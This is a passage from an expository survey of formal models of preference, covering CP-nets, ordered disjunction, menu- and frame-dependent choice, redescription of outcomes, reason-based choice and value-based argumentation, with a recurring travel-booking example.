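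Ties cause a similar problem. Suppose the traveller doesn't mind which day she goes, but still wants to fly on weekdays and take the train at weekends. If "doesn't mind" means indifference, then a weekday flight beats a weekday train, which ties with a weekend train, which beats a weekend flight, which ties with the weekday flight. So the weekday flight is better than itself. If the interviewer instead leaves the two days unranked, the contradiction disappears, because a weekday flight still beats a weekday train and a weekend train still beats a weekend flight, but no weekday trip is ranked against a weekend one. "I don't mind" could mean indifference or a preferential gap, but here only a gap fits her other statements.

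### Importance between features

A CP-net can't express every ordering. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, note that counting proves this. With two yes-or-no features, each feature has four possible tables: one value is always better, the other is always better, or the preference depends on the other feature in one of two ways. That makes 16 networks, but there are 24 ways to order the four outcomes without ties. Only 8 of these orderings follow in full from some network. For instance, the diner may prefer her red wine with meat to her white wine with fish, but a CP-net gives her no way to record this, because the two meals differ in both features.

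This limits how much a network can express, but it doesn't force anyone to misstate their preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues observe that every preference ordering agrees with some CP-net if loops are allowed.

Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak introduced one extension, the TCP-net, in 2002. It adds statements about which features matter more, and these statements can also be conditional. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a traveler who flies at night cares more about getting a better seat than a better airline.

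Suppose the traveller adds that on weekdays the mode matters more to her than the seat. She then prefers the weekday flight with an aisle seat to the weekday train with a window seat. By transitivity, she also prefers that flight to the weekend train and the weekend flight, both with window seats, so this one statement ranks three of the six unranked pairs. If she adds that the day always matters more than the seat, and that the mode matters more than the seat at weekends too, she ranks the other three. Her preferences are then lexical, with the seat last.

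Importance statements don't measure how much more one feature matters than another. Representing a window seat as worth 20 euros and a weekday as worth 50, for example, requires weights. Boutilier and colleagues also leave out risk, so a CP-net doesn't rank lotteries.

### Rules with second choices

A conditional preference can also be part of a program's rules. In 2002 Brewka added a connective called ordered disjunction to logic programming, a style of programming in which the programmer states rules and the computer finds sets of facts that fit them, called answer sets. The rule

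A × B ← C

means that if C holds, the program should make A true if possible, and otherwise B. To choose a hotel for a conference, for example, someone could write "walking distance × hotel transport × public transport".

Such rules can work with incomplete information. In one of Brewka's examples, a person with a free afternoon prefers the cinema to the beach unless it is hot, in which case the preference is reversed. The program assumes that summer days are hot unless it has contrary information. With no facts about the weather, it selects the cinema. Given only that it is summer, it selects the beach. If it is also raining, the beach is still preferred, but rain rules it out, so the program selects the cinema. A CP-net could record the two preferences, but it cannot infer from the season that the day is probably hot.

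To rank answer sets, Brewka gives each rule a degree of satisfaction. The degree is 1 if the first choice is true, 2 if the best choice that holds is the second, and so on. A rule whose condition is false also gets 1. One answer set is better than another if the rules it satisfies to degree 1 include all those that the other does, and at least one more. If both satisfy the same rules to degree 1, the comparison moves on to degree 2. The traveller's preferences about day and mode give these degrees:

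| Trip | weekday × weekend | flight × train, if weekday | train × flight, if weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday flight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weekday train | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weekend train | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weekend flight | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The weekday flight is still best, but the weekday train and the weekend train are now unranked relative to each other, because each gets a 1 where the other gets a 2. The CP-net ranked the weekday train higher because the two trips match on all other features. Brewka's method instead requires that they satisfy the other rules equally well, which they don't.

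Brewka's method also leaves the weekday train and the weekend flight unranked, although the weekend flight goes against the traveller's preferences about both day and mode. The weekend flight gets a 1 for the second rule only because it isn't on a weekday. Adding up the degrees would put the weekend flight last, with a total of 5, and tie the two trains at 4. Brewka considers adding them but is wary of it, because a drop from first to second choice would then count equally in every rule.

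Ranked answer sets don't determine what to do under uncertainty. Brewka shows this with an example from Savage. A cook has put five fresh eggs in an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it directly, break it into a cup first and then have to wash the cup, or throw it away. The best answer set is the one in which the cook adds the egg directly and it turns out to be fresh. A program that acts on the best answer set therefore adds the egg as if it were certain to be fresh, which is wishful thinking. A program that compares the worst result of each action throws the egg away.

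Brewka then tries numerical penalties: 1 for washing the cup, 5 for an omelette with five eggs and 50 for no omelette. If the egg is equally likely to be fresh or rotten, the average penalty is 25 for adding it directly, 5 for throwing it away and 3.5 for using the cup. With these penalties, the cup is best whenever the chance of a rotten egg is between about 2 and 80 per cent. So reaching the sensible answer requires both numbers for the outcomes and at least a rough probability, as in Savage's own theory.

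### Priorities among desires

An agent can settle conflicts between its conditional preferences by ranking the preferences themselves. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre model an agent with belief rules and desire rules. The belief rules give the expected consequences of a decision, such as getting an aisle seat after booking late. The desire rules have the form "if x, I want y", and the agent ranks them by importance, without ties. A decision leaves a desire unreached if the decision's expected consequences include x but not y.

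To rank two decisions, the agent uses its priorities among desires to compare the sets of desires that the decisions leave unreached. A first set is at least as bad as a second if, for every desire found only in the second, the first contains a more important desire that the second lacks. In practice, the agent finds the most important desire that only one of the decisions leaves unreached, and rejects that decision.

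Suppose the traveller's desires, from most to least important, are these:

1. travel on a weekday;
2. if it is a weekday, fly;
3. if it is a weekend, take the train;
4. have a window seat.

The weekday flight with an aisle seat leaves only desire 4 unreached, while the weekday train with a window seat leaves only desire 2 unreached, so the flight is better. The priorities rank all eight trips this way. They always give a complete and transitive ordering of decisions, and two decisions tie only if they leave the same desires unreached.

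If the traveller swaps the first two desires, the weekday train drops to last place, below even the weekend flight. Her most important desire is now to fly if she travels on a weekday, and she can avoid leaving it unreached by travelling at the weekend. Dastani and van der Torre give an abstract example with the same structure. In travel terms, a woman would like to bring her dog, but her more important desire is to have a hotel that accepts dogs if she brings it. The only hotel refuses dogs, so she sensibly leaves the dog at home. It is less clear that a traveller who insists on flying on weekdays would rather fly at the weekend than take a weekday train. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether making a condition false is an acceptable way of dealing with a desire.

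Dastani and van der Torre also describe the agent's choices in terms of goals. A decision's positive goals are the things wanted under the desires it reaches, and its negative goals are the conditions of the desires it avoids triggering. Any feasible decision that meets the same goals as a best decision leaves no further desire unreached, so it is also a best decision. An agent that ranks its decisions by unreached desires therefore also behaves as if it were pursuing a set of goals, though someone must find a best decision before identifying those goals.

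## Preferences that depend on the menu or the framing

A traveller who flies on weekdays and takes the train at weekends has a fixed ranking of complete trips, because the day is part of the outcome. She may still look as if she keeps changing her mind about trains.

Other preferences seem to change while the outcomes stay the same. An agent might prefer a flight to a train when a website offers only those two, but prefer the train when the website adds a third trip or preselects the train. Many theorists treat all such changes as mistakes. Others, notably the economist Amartya Sen, think some are reasonable. If they are right, no single ordering of the options can represent what the agent wants.

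### What an ordering requires of choices

A choice function takes a menu and returns the options the agent would accept from it. If the agent follows an ordering, its choice function satisfies a condition that Sen labelled α. Under this condition, an agent that accepts an option from a menu also accepts it from any part of that menu that includes the option. This follows because an option at least as good as everything on the full menu is also at least as good as everything on part of it.

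An agent with preferential gaps still obeys the condition if it settles for maximal options, because removing options can't add one that the agent strictly prefers to X. Such an agent may buy T from a menu of three trips and F from a menu of two, but it would have accepted either trip both times.

The rule of taking the cheapest trip within 10 kg of the cleanest one breaks the condition, because the agent chose Y over Z only when X was also on the menu.

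Condition α is necessary for an ordering but not sufficient. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe someone who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. An observer who ignores the mood sees this person accept the first or third of three options, but never the second. From any pair, the person sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. These choices satisfy α, yet no preference relation explains them. Excluding the second option from the menu of three would require another option to be preferred to it, but the person sometimes chooses it over each of the others in pairs. A further condition, γ, rules this out by requiring that an agent who accepts an option from each of two menus also accept it from the combined menu. Sen proved in 1971 that an agent whose choices satisfy both α and γ is choosing maximal options under some strict preference without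 cycles.

### Sen's examples

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that someone can break such conditions for good reasons. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket takes nothing, though he would like it. If the basket holds two apples, he takes one.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| nothing, apple | nothing |
| nothing, apple, second apple | apple |

He accepts the apple from the larger menu and refuses it from the smaller one, which violates α.

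In another of Sen's cases, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a similar example in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs may be good enough to cook a steak well.

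The invitation and the restaurant are the easier cases for the standard model, because the menu gives information about the options. The offer of cocaine changes the guest's estimate of what an afternoon with this host would be like. His ranking of possible afternoons can stay fixed while his beliefs change. The booking agent likewise switched between waiting and paying when it revised the probability that the airline would drop its fee.

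The fruit basket is a harder case because a second apple gives the guest no new information about the first. Instead, it means that taking the first would no longer leave the others without an apple. A similar norm can produce a cycle. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) recounts a version in which a friend offers two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, he politely takes the small one.

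Sen concluded that the idea of internally consistent choice is "essentially confused", because one can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The two choices from the basket make sense for a guest who cares about manners, but would be inconsistent for someone who cared only about fruit.

### Choice with frames

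Salant and Rubinstein model choices that depend on framing as well as on the menu. Their extended choice function assigns an option to each pair (A, f), where A is the menu and f is a frame. A frame is information the chooser can observe that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the order of names on a ballot and the option a shop preselects. The day of the week isn't a frame for the traveller, because it gives her a reason to prefer one kind of transport.

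Suppose a traveller counts the preselected trip as 30 euros cheaper than it is. With w = 0.4, the full cost is 192 euros for the flight and 218 for the train. If the website preselects the train, she counts it as 188 euros and books it. Otherwise she books the flight. An observer who doesn't record what the website preselected sees her book the train on some days and the flight on others.

Salant and Rubinstein ask when a preference relation could reproduce everything such an observer sees. Their first result covers agents who choose according to one ordering in each frame. It also assumes a version of γ, which requires that if the agent chooses X from each of two menus, perhaps in different frames, then it chooses X from the combined menu in some frame. The options the agent chooses from a menu in at least one frame are then exactly the menu's maximal options under a transitive strict preference,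 which may be incomplete. This preference ranks X above Y if the agent chooses X over Y in every frame.

The traveller with the 30-euro bonus fits this result. She chooses the same trip regardless of which one the website preselects only if that trip is more than 30 euros cheaper than the other. The preference relation defined by these consistent choices is one of Luce's semiorders, so without knowing which trip was preselected, nobody could tell whether she favours the preselected trip or doesn't notice differences of up to 30 euros.

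Under a stronger version of the combining condition, the relation is a complete ordering, but it may still not describe what the agent wants. Suppose a traveller books the first trip on the list whose full cost is under 220 euros, or the last trip if there is none. She might book the flight or the train, depending on the list, so the resulting ordering ranks them equally. Yet the flight is 26 euros better by her own reckoning, and a website designed to help her would list it first.

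Limited attention causes a worse problem. Suppose a website always lists the bus first, the flight second and the train third, but the traveller prefers the train to the flight and the flight to the bus. If she compares only the first two trips listed, she books the flight from the full list. If the bus sells out, she compares the flight with the train and books the train. These choices violate α even though the frame hasn't changed, and no norm justifies the violation. If her attention varies between one, two and three trips, she sometimes books each of them. The relation that reproduces her choices then ranks none of the trips, even though she has a complete ranking of them. In general, that relation ranks one option above another only if both the attention order and the preference order do, so it doesn't show which of the two orders is her preference.

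Salant and Rubinstein therefore recommend modelling the frame explicitly, and they doubt that choices identify a person's well-being. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disagrees with their approach to welfare and argues that frames matter for welfare even though the person can't control them when choosing.

The wording of an option can also act as a frame. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) defines preferences over descriptions of actions instead of over functions from states to outcomes. In one of its examples, people might react differently to a law that every citizen must earn at least 15 dollars an hour and a law that every business owner must pay at least that much, even if the two are equivalent.

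In their model, a description specifies what an action makes true but leaves the rest open. "Raise the minimum wage to 15 dollars" doesn't settle whether businesses will close. The agent fills in the details by imagining the closest state in which the description is true, then maximises expected utility. This gives it a complete ordering over descriptions. If two wordings lead it to imagine different side effects, its preference between them rests on a prediction, much like the tea guest's. The two predictions can't both be right if the laws are equivalent, so the model explains the framing effect but doesn't show that it is reasonable.

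### Agents as functions of the whole decision problem

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) starts from a broader notion of an agent. It represents a decision problem, called a context, as a function p that assigns an outcome to each action. For someone choosing a flight by price alone, p is the price list. An agent is then a higher-order function, meaning a function that takes another function as input. It takes p and returns the set of outcomes the agent finds acceptable.

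Such an agent is context-independent if it gives the same answer to any two problems with the same attainable outcomes, regardless of which actions lead to which outcomes. Hedges and colleagues prove that, if there are at least as many actions as outcomes, the context-independent agents are exactly those that a choice function on menus of outcomes can describe. An agent with an ordering is a special case in which the choice function picks the best or maximal outcomes from each menu.

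| Kind of agent | What its choice depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an ordering | attainable outcomes and a fixed comparison between them | buys the cheapest wine |
| Has a choice function | attainable outcomes only | buys the second most expensive wine |
| Higher-order | how each action leads to its outcome | votes for whoever will win |

The wine buyer considers only which prices are available, but his choices still violate α. He buys the 30-euro wine when the options cost 20, 30 and 40 euros, but switches to the 20-euro wine if the 40-euro wine sells out.

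The voter is one of three judges who choose between two contestants by majority. He doesn't care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. If the other two judges both back the first contestant, she wins however he votes, yet he accepts only a vote for her. If the other two split, his vote decides the result, and he accepts either vote. An ordering of the two contestants can't express his goal. In the notation above, he looks for a vote x such that p(x) = x.

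Another agent prefers destinations that it can reach in many ways. If one highway leads to the first beach, two to the second and three to the third, it drives to the third, in case of traffic jams. If roadworks close two of the highways to the third beach, it drives to the second, although it can still reach all three. Hedges and colleagues also describe an agent that takes the most profitable honest action, and another that is honest unless a dishonest action would pay more than some threshold.

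They concede that a utility function could reproduce the judge's behaviour if it assigned 1 to a vote for the winner and 0 to any other vote. But the modeller would have to work out who wins after each vote and then leave the judge to choose between 1 and 0. The higher-order version puts the goal inside the model, and it can be reused in other voting problems.

If the function from problems to acceptable outcomes can be anything, it rules out no behaviour, and knowing its value for one problem doesn't help an observer predict its value for the next. An ordering does support such predictions. A higher-order model becomes informative only when someone specifies a particular rule, as Hedges and colleagues do in each example.

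### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of orderings have a direct answer to the fruit basket. The guest isn't choosing between the same outcomes in the two cases, because taking the last apple differs from taking an apple and leaving one for the others. His ordering is

an apple with another left ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple,

and both of his choices follow from it. The menu has joined the outcome, as the day did for the traveller, so what looked like menu dependence becomes a conditional preference.

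In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine this defence for Sen's cases, the Allais paradox and the Ellsberg paradox (in which people favour bets with known odds). The usual redescription for the Allais paradox distinguishes winning nothing from winning nothing after turning down a certain prize. In *Expected Utility, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) say that the philosopher Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) largely endorses the strategy for the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes.

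Redescription can make a model much larger. If there are ten possible trips, each appears on 512 possible menus, so labelling every trip with its menu turns ten outcomes into 5,120. The ordering must also rank outcomes that nobody could choose between. For example, no basket offers both the last apple and an apple that leaves another behind.

Sen worries, in a passage that Hedges and colleagues quote, that the redescribed ordering is "a devised construction" and may not be what the person wants. The guest may want the last apple more than anything else on the table but leave it because of a rule. In Sen's alternative, the agent first removes the options its rules forbid and then takes the best of the rest. The guest then has one fixed ordering, which ranks an apple above nothing, and a rule against taking the last piece.

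Both models give the same choices here, but the first builds manners into the ordering, while the second states them as a separate rule. If manners change, the second model needs a new rule but can keep its ordering. But a simple ban can't describe someone who would take the last apple if he were hungry enough. The first model can, if its redescribed outcomes also record his hunger.

### Where redescription has to stop

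The serious objection to redescription is that it can make any pattern of choices, however erratic, count as maximising utility. Suppose a theorist labels every outcome with the menu it came from. No labelled outcome then appears on two menus, so the agent's choice from one menu can't conflict with its choice from another. If the theorist then assigns utility 1 to whatever the agent chooses from each menu and 0 to everything else, any agent that picks one option from each menu maximises utility. That includes the program that booked F when offered F and T, but booked T when F-minus was also available.

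The philosopher John Broome pressed this objection with the story of Maurice, which Mamou reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, his preferences form an ordering:

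home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering).

Broome asked where this would end, since a theorist could split outcomes to excuse any cycle, and transitivity would then forbid nothing.

He proposed two possible limits. One is that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets the theorist draw any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes unless some difference justifies a preference. Under either limit, Maurice's defence depends on whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward. If it isn't, staying at home has the same place in his ranking in both cases, and his preferences are cyclic again.

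This limit separates the earlier examples fairly well. A guest can reasonably care about whether others are left without an apple, so the redescription is allowed. Preselecting a train doesn't make it faster, cheaper or cleaner, so the traveller with the 30-euro bonus can't defend herself by calling the preselected train a different outcome, unless switching takes effort. The case of the second most expensive wine is less clear, because some people may reasonably want to look neither stingy nor extravagant.

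Accepting Broome's limit means accepting that rationality requires more than consistency. He directed the argument at followers of David Hume. According to *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational on its own, although some combinations are. But under Broome's limit, it is irrational on its own to prefer a preselected train to an otherwise identical one. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either accept every pattern of choice or stop being a Humean. His limit also supports much of Sen's position, because nobody can check Maurice's choices for consistency without first judging which of his concerns are reasonable.

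A Humean could try to distinguish rational from irrational preferences by what the agent cares about. James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how the two are related. Maurice's preferences are rational if he does, but not if he just hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would, hypothetically, prefer staying at home (in the version where only Rome was on offer) to mountaineering.

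Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home on any menu, and she loves Rome even more, so she prefers it to mountaineering. But visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every such comparison, including the two versions of Rome, but an agent would then have to settle very many choices it could never face to count as rational. Mamou holds that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory has to determine which descriptions qualify.

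Anyone who wants to use an ordering for prediction can adopt a less ambitious limit. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who discussed Baccelli and Mongin's paper in 2022, would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function, though he allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. For the guest, the constraint could be that the menu matters only through whether he would be taking the last piece. A theorist can then predict that he will also leave the last pear and that he will take an apple from a basket of five, neither of which follows from labelling every outcome with its menu.

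## Preferences derived from values and reasons

An observer can predict that the dinner guest will leave the last pear as well as the last apple only by knowing his reason. On one view, the same is true of preferences in general, because they result from an agent's values and reasons, so a model should represent both.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, imagine asking someone why they chose teaching over banking. "Because I preferred it" is true but hardly explains anything. A better answer is that they saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the status quo, and cared more about society and learning. An ordering inferred from past choices is also of limited practical use, because it supports predictions only about options it already ranks.

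### Reasons as salient properties

In Dietrich and List's model, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties and attends to only some of them at a time. For the three trips from the money pump, "cheap" means under 100 euros, "fast" means under 6 hours and "clean" means under 50 kg of CO2.

| Trip | Cheap | Fast | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | yes | yes | no |
| Train | no | no | yes |
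| Bus | yes | no | yes |

The properties that affect the agent's preferences at a given moment are the motivationally salient ones. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, write M for the set of these properties and define preference by the rule

A ≿ B in state M exactly when A's properties in M rank at least as high as B's properties in M.

The ranking of bundles stays fixed while M changes. Suppose a traveller ranks them like this:

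{cheap, clean} > {cheap, fast} > {clean} > {fast} > no properties.

Her preferences among the trips then depend on what she has in mind.

| Salient properties | Flight | Train | Bus | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, fast, clean | {cheap, fast} | {clean} | {cheap, clean} | bus ≻ flight ≻ train |
| fast, clean | {fast} | {clean} | {clean} | train ∼ bus ≻ flight |
| fast | {fast} | none | none | flight ≻ train ∼ bus |

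A traveler prefers the flight to the train when she thinks about everything, but prefers the train when she forgets about price. If she also forgets about emissions, she prefers the flight again. A website that shows fares only at checkout might make people forget about price, even if they know the fares. Dietrich and List's example has four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. One ranking of bundles of these properties gives four orderings of the cakes, depending on whether the agent attends to both properties, only sweetness, only healthiness, or neither.

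They support the definition with two axioms. The first is that an agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. The second is that making a further property salient doesn't change the agent's preference between two options that both lack it. The second axiom could fail in practice. An advertisement for sleeper cabins might make both the bus and the day train less appealing to a traveller, but affect one more than the other.

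The ranking of bundles can also have gaps. If the traveller couldn't rank {cheap, fast} against {clean}, she would have a preferential gap between the flight and the train when she considered all three properties. The gap would disappear if she forgot about price, because she would only have to compare {fast} with {clean}. So considering more of the properties that matter can create a gap.

### When the context changes what matters

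The 2016 version of the model adds a function that assigns a set of salient properties to each context. It also allows properties that depend on the menu, such as not being the last fruit of its kind. Dietrich and List illustrate the use of both additions with two invented dinner guests. Polite Pauline ranks any fruit she can politely take above any she can't, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Weak-willed William ranks bundles of properties in the same way, but he stops considering politeness when he smells chocolate.

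If the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, both guests take an apple, because taking the only banana would be impolite. The host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline still takes an apple, but William now sees the fruits only as big or small and takes the banana.

Neither guest's choices fit a fixed ordering of fruit. In the model, Pauline always cares about the same things, one of which involves the menu, while William cares about different things in different contexts. Dietrich and List associate Pauline's pattern with sophisticated choice and William's with bounded rationality, though they don't claim these links always hold.

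Such a model could fit almost any behaviour if it included enough properties and enough shifts of attention. Dietrich and List limit this freedom by requiring the modeller to list the candidate properties. The modeller can then claim that an agent's concerns differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property, such as whether there is chocolate. They prove that, relative to a given list, choices have a reason-based explanation if and only if they satisfy three axioms. One axiom requires the agent to choose the same bundles in any two contexts that offer the same bundles. A longer list makes the axioms easier to satisfy, as Dietrich and List acknowledge, and so makes the model harder to test. They also acknowledge that listing every conceivable property would be bad method.

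A short list of properties gives predictions about new trips, which an ordering of known trips can't. Suppose a company introduces a coach that costs 60 euros, takes 11 hours and emits 25 kg. It has the same three-property description as the bus, so the traveller should be indifferent between them and, with all three properties in mind, prefer the coach to the flight. A conditional preference such as "the flight if I can see the fares, otherwise the train" fits her earlier choices between those two trips but implies nothing about the coach. The prediction is crude because yes-or-no properties treat a 60-euro coach and a 99-euro coach alike. Dietrich and List mention that the approach can handle properties that come in degrees but leave this aside.

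### Arguments that promote values

People also give reasons to one another. In an example from *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009), Trevor and Katie have to get to Paris for a conference. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quicker, and Katie argues for the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny what the other says, yet they may still disagree. The philosopher John Searle explained such cases by direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, so a factual dispute has a right answer. In deciding what to do, people try to make the world fit what they want, and they can reasonably want different things.

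The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon built a formal model of such disagreements, which he presented first in 2002 and then in a journal article in 2003. Following the philosopher Chaim Perelman, he took an argument's strength to depend on the values it advances and on how its audience ranks them. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extends a framework by Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In Dung's framework every attack succeeds unless something else defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon attaches a value to each argument and introduces audiences, which differ in how they rank the values. His central definition is:

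X defeats Y for an audience exactly when X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's.

An audience can then accept a set of arguments if no member defeats another and, whenever an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that outside argument.

For the three trips, take one argument each:

- take the bus, because it is the cheapest (thrift);
- take the flight, because it is the fastest (speed);
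- take the train, because it emits the least (sustainability).

Each argument attacks the other two, since the traveller can take only one trip. Suppose a green audience ranks sustainability first, thrift second and speed third, while a hurried audience ranks speed first, sustainability second and thrift third.

| Attack | Green audience | Hurried audience |
|---|---|---|
| Bus on flight | succeeds | fails |
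| Flight on bus | fails | succeeds |
| Bus on train | fails | fails |
| Train on bus | succeeds | succeeds |
| Flight on train | fails | succeeds |
| Train on flight | succeeds | fails |
| Accepted argument | train | flight |

Facts need separate treatment, because preferring trains does not make them run during a strike. Bench-Capon treats truth as a value that every audience must rank first, since ranking another value above it would be wishful thinking. If someone adds the argument that there are no trains today, it defeats the argument for the train, so the green audience chooses the bus instead, while the hurried audience still flies.

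If no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value, each audience accepts exactly one maximal set of arguments. This is because a loop involving two or more values must contain an attack on an argument whose value ranks above the attacker's, and that attack fails, which breaks the loop. Bench-Capon regards a loop within a single value as a dilemma that people should resolve before they start arguing. That seems too strict, because such loops can arise in ordinary situations. Trevor and Katie would both be bored travelling alone, which is as much a reason for both to take the train as for both to take the plane, so ranking the avoidance of boredom first doesn't settle which they should take.

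The model can also reveal agreement between people who rank values differently. In a case Bench-Capon takes from legal philosophy, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. The case involves a chain of four arguments.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal may use another's property to save his life | life | none |
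| Infringement: it is wrong to violate Carla's property rights | property | necessity |
| Compensation: if Hal pays her back, he hasn't violated them | property | infringement |
| Poverty: Hal need not pay, since nobody should die for being poor | life | compensation |

Without values, the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument, so the infringement argument stands and defeats the necessity argument. The poverty argument was meant to help Hal, but it leads to the conclusion that he was not justified. With values, the necessity argument survives under either ranking. If life ranks above property, the infringement argument fails to defeat it. If property ranks above life, the poverty argument fails to defeat the compensation argument, which then defeats the infringement argument. Both audiences accept that Hal was justified and disagree only about whether he has to pay.

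Checking whether an argument holds for every audience can take a long time, because ten values can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. *Value-based Argumentation*, a 2021 survey by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports that deciding whether any audience can accept a given argument is NP-complete. The calculation is quick for a single known ranking, and real disputes often depend on only two or three values.

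### Why a ranked list of values is not enough

In the example with two audiences, each trip promoted only the value on which it did best. But by the earlier definitions, the flight is both cheap and fast, and the bus is both cheap and clean. Bench-Capon's model doesn't cover this case because it gives each argument only one value. Kaci and van der Torre (2008) extend his model to arguments that promote several values in *Preference-based argumentation*, and find that "sustainability matters more than thrift" then has several readings.

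On the strictest reading, every argument for a clean trip ranks above every argument for a cheap one. This is impossible here, because the bus is both clean and cheap and would have to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre focus on two weaker readings, because they can express any preference of the strictest kind using either one.

| Reading of "sustainability over thrift" | What follows | Accepted argument |
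|---|---|---|
| Some argument for a clean trip ranks above every argument for a cheap one | train above both flight and bus | train |
| Every argument for a clean trip ranks above some argument for a cheap one | train and bus above flight | none |

On the reading in the bottom row, their method ranks the train and the bus equally, so each defeats the other, and a cautious audience accepts neither. Both readings are natural, but only one determines which the traveller should book. If "clean" had meant under 25 kg instead of under 50, the bus would not have qualified, and the train would have won on all three readings. So the choice also depends on the threshold someone sets for promoting a value.

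A ranked list also leaves out how much of one value is worth giving up for another. Two travellers could both say sustainability matters most to them and still book different trips, because they give different weight to a kilogram of CO2. A third might treat sustainability as a strict priority and refuse the flight whatever its other advantages. Value-based argumentation has no degrees, so in the simple case of three rival trips it rejects the flight for anyone who ranks sustainability first, as the third traveller would.

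Researchers who build software agents need a more explicit link between values and actions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an argument scheme with five parts: in certain circumstances, an agent should perform an action to bring about new circumstances, which realise a goal, which promotes a value. Trevor and Katie have the same goal, to be in Paris, so their dispute is about the values that different ways of getting there promote. An opponent can challenge an argument of this form with 17 critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether another action would promote the same value, and whether the action has a side effect that demotes a different value.

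Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent the situation as a network of states so that a program can construct and test such arguments. Each transition between states is a joint action, made up of one action by each agent, and is labelled to show whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. They apply this to an old puzzle in which a farmer has to get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Without him there, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer cares most about keeping the chicken and the seeds, then about making progress, and then about the dog's company. He gets everything across by choosing the best move under this ranking at each step, without looking ahead.

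But this works only because the modellers chose the values carefully, and much of the solution is in how they defined progress. Halfway through, the farmer must row the chicken back to where it started. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count this as a smaller setback to progress than returning to an earlier position. If they had treated the two as equal setbacks, the farmer would have preferred to row the dog back, because he is fond of it, and this would have undone his previous move.

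Some researchers have tried to avoid such tailoring by starting from a general theory of human values, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory or Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, a very general list is often not the best fit for a particular problem, and modellers still commonly choose values for the problem in hand. The agent's values are then largely the modeller's account of what is at stake.

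### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Two travellers may both prefer the train to the flight, one because of the emissions and the other because she is afraid of flying. If an airline introduces a low-emission electric plane, the first may switch to it and the second won't. We couldn't predict this difference from their shared preference alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option as better without specifying in what way. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it. To extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse, we need to know which thick concepts produced them.

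Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model human decisions in three stages:

1. Evaluate. A separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options. For the traveller, thrift puts the bus first, speed puts the flight first and sustainability puts the train first.
2. Commensurate. Another procedure combines these evaluations into an ordering as far as it can, and may record why it made a particular trade-off. The result can depend on the context and can leave some pairs unranked.
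3. Decide. The person chooses an action or a plan using whatever ordering has resulted, complete or not.

The traveller who puts a range of 0.2 to 1 euro on a kilogram of CO2 can't rank the flight F against the train T when she is on holiday. On business trips, her employer sets the figure at 0.2 euro, so she can rank them and explain why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a graver case, in which someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may evaluate both options clearly but have no way to combine the evaluations.

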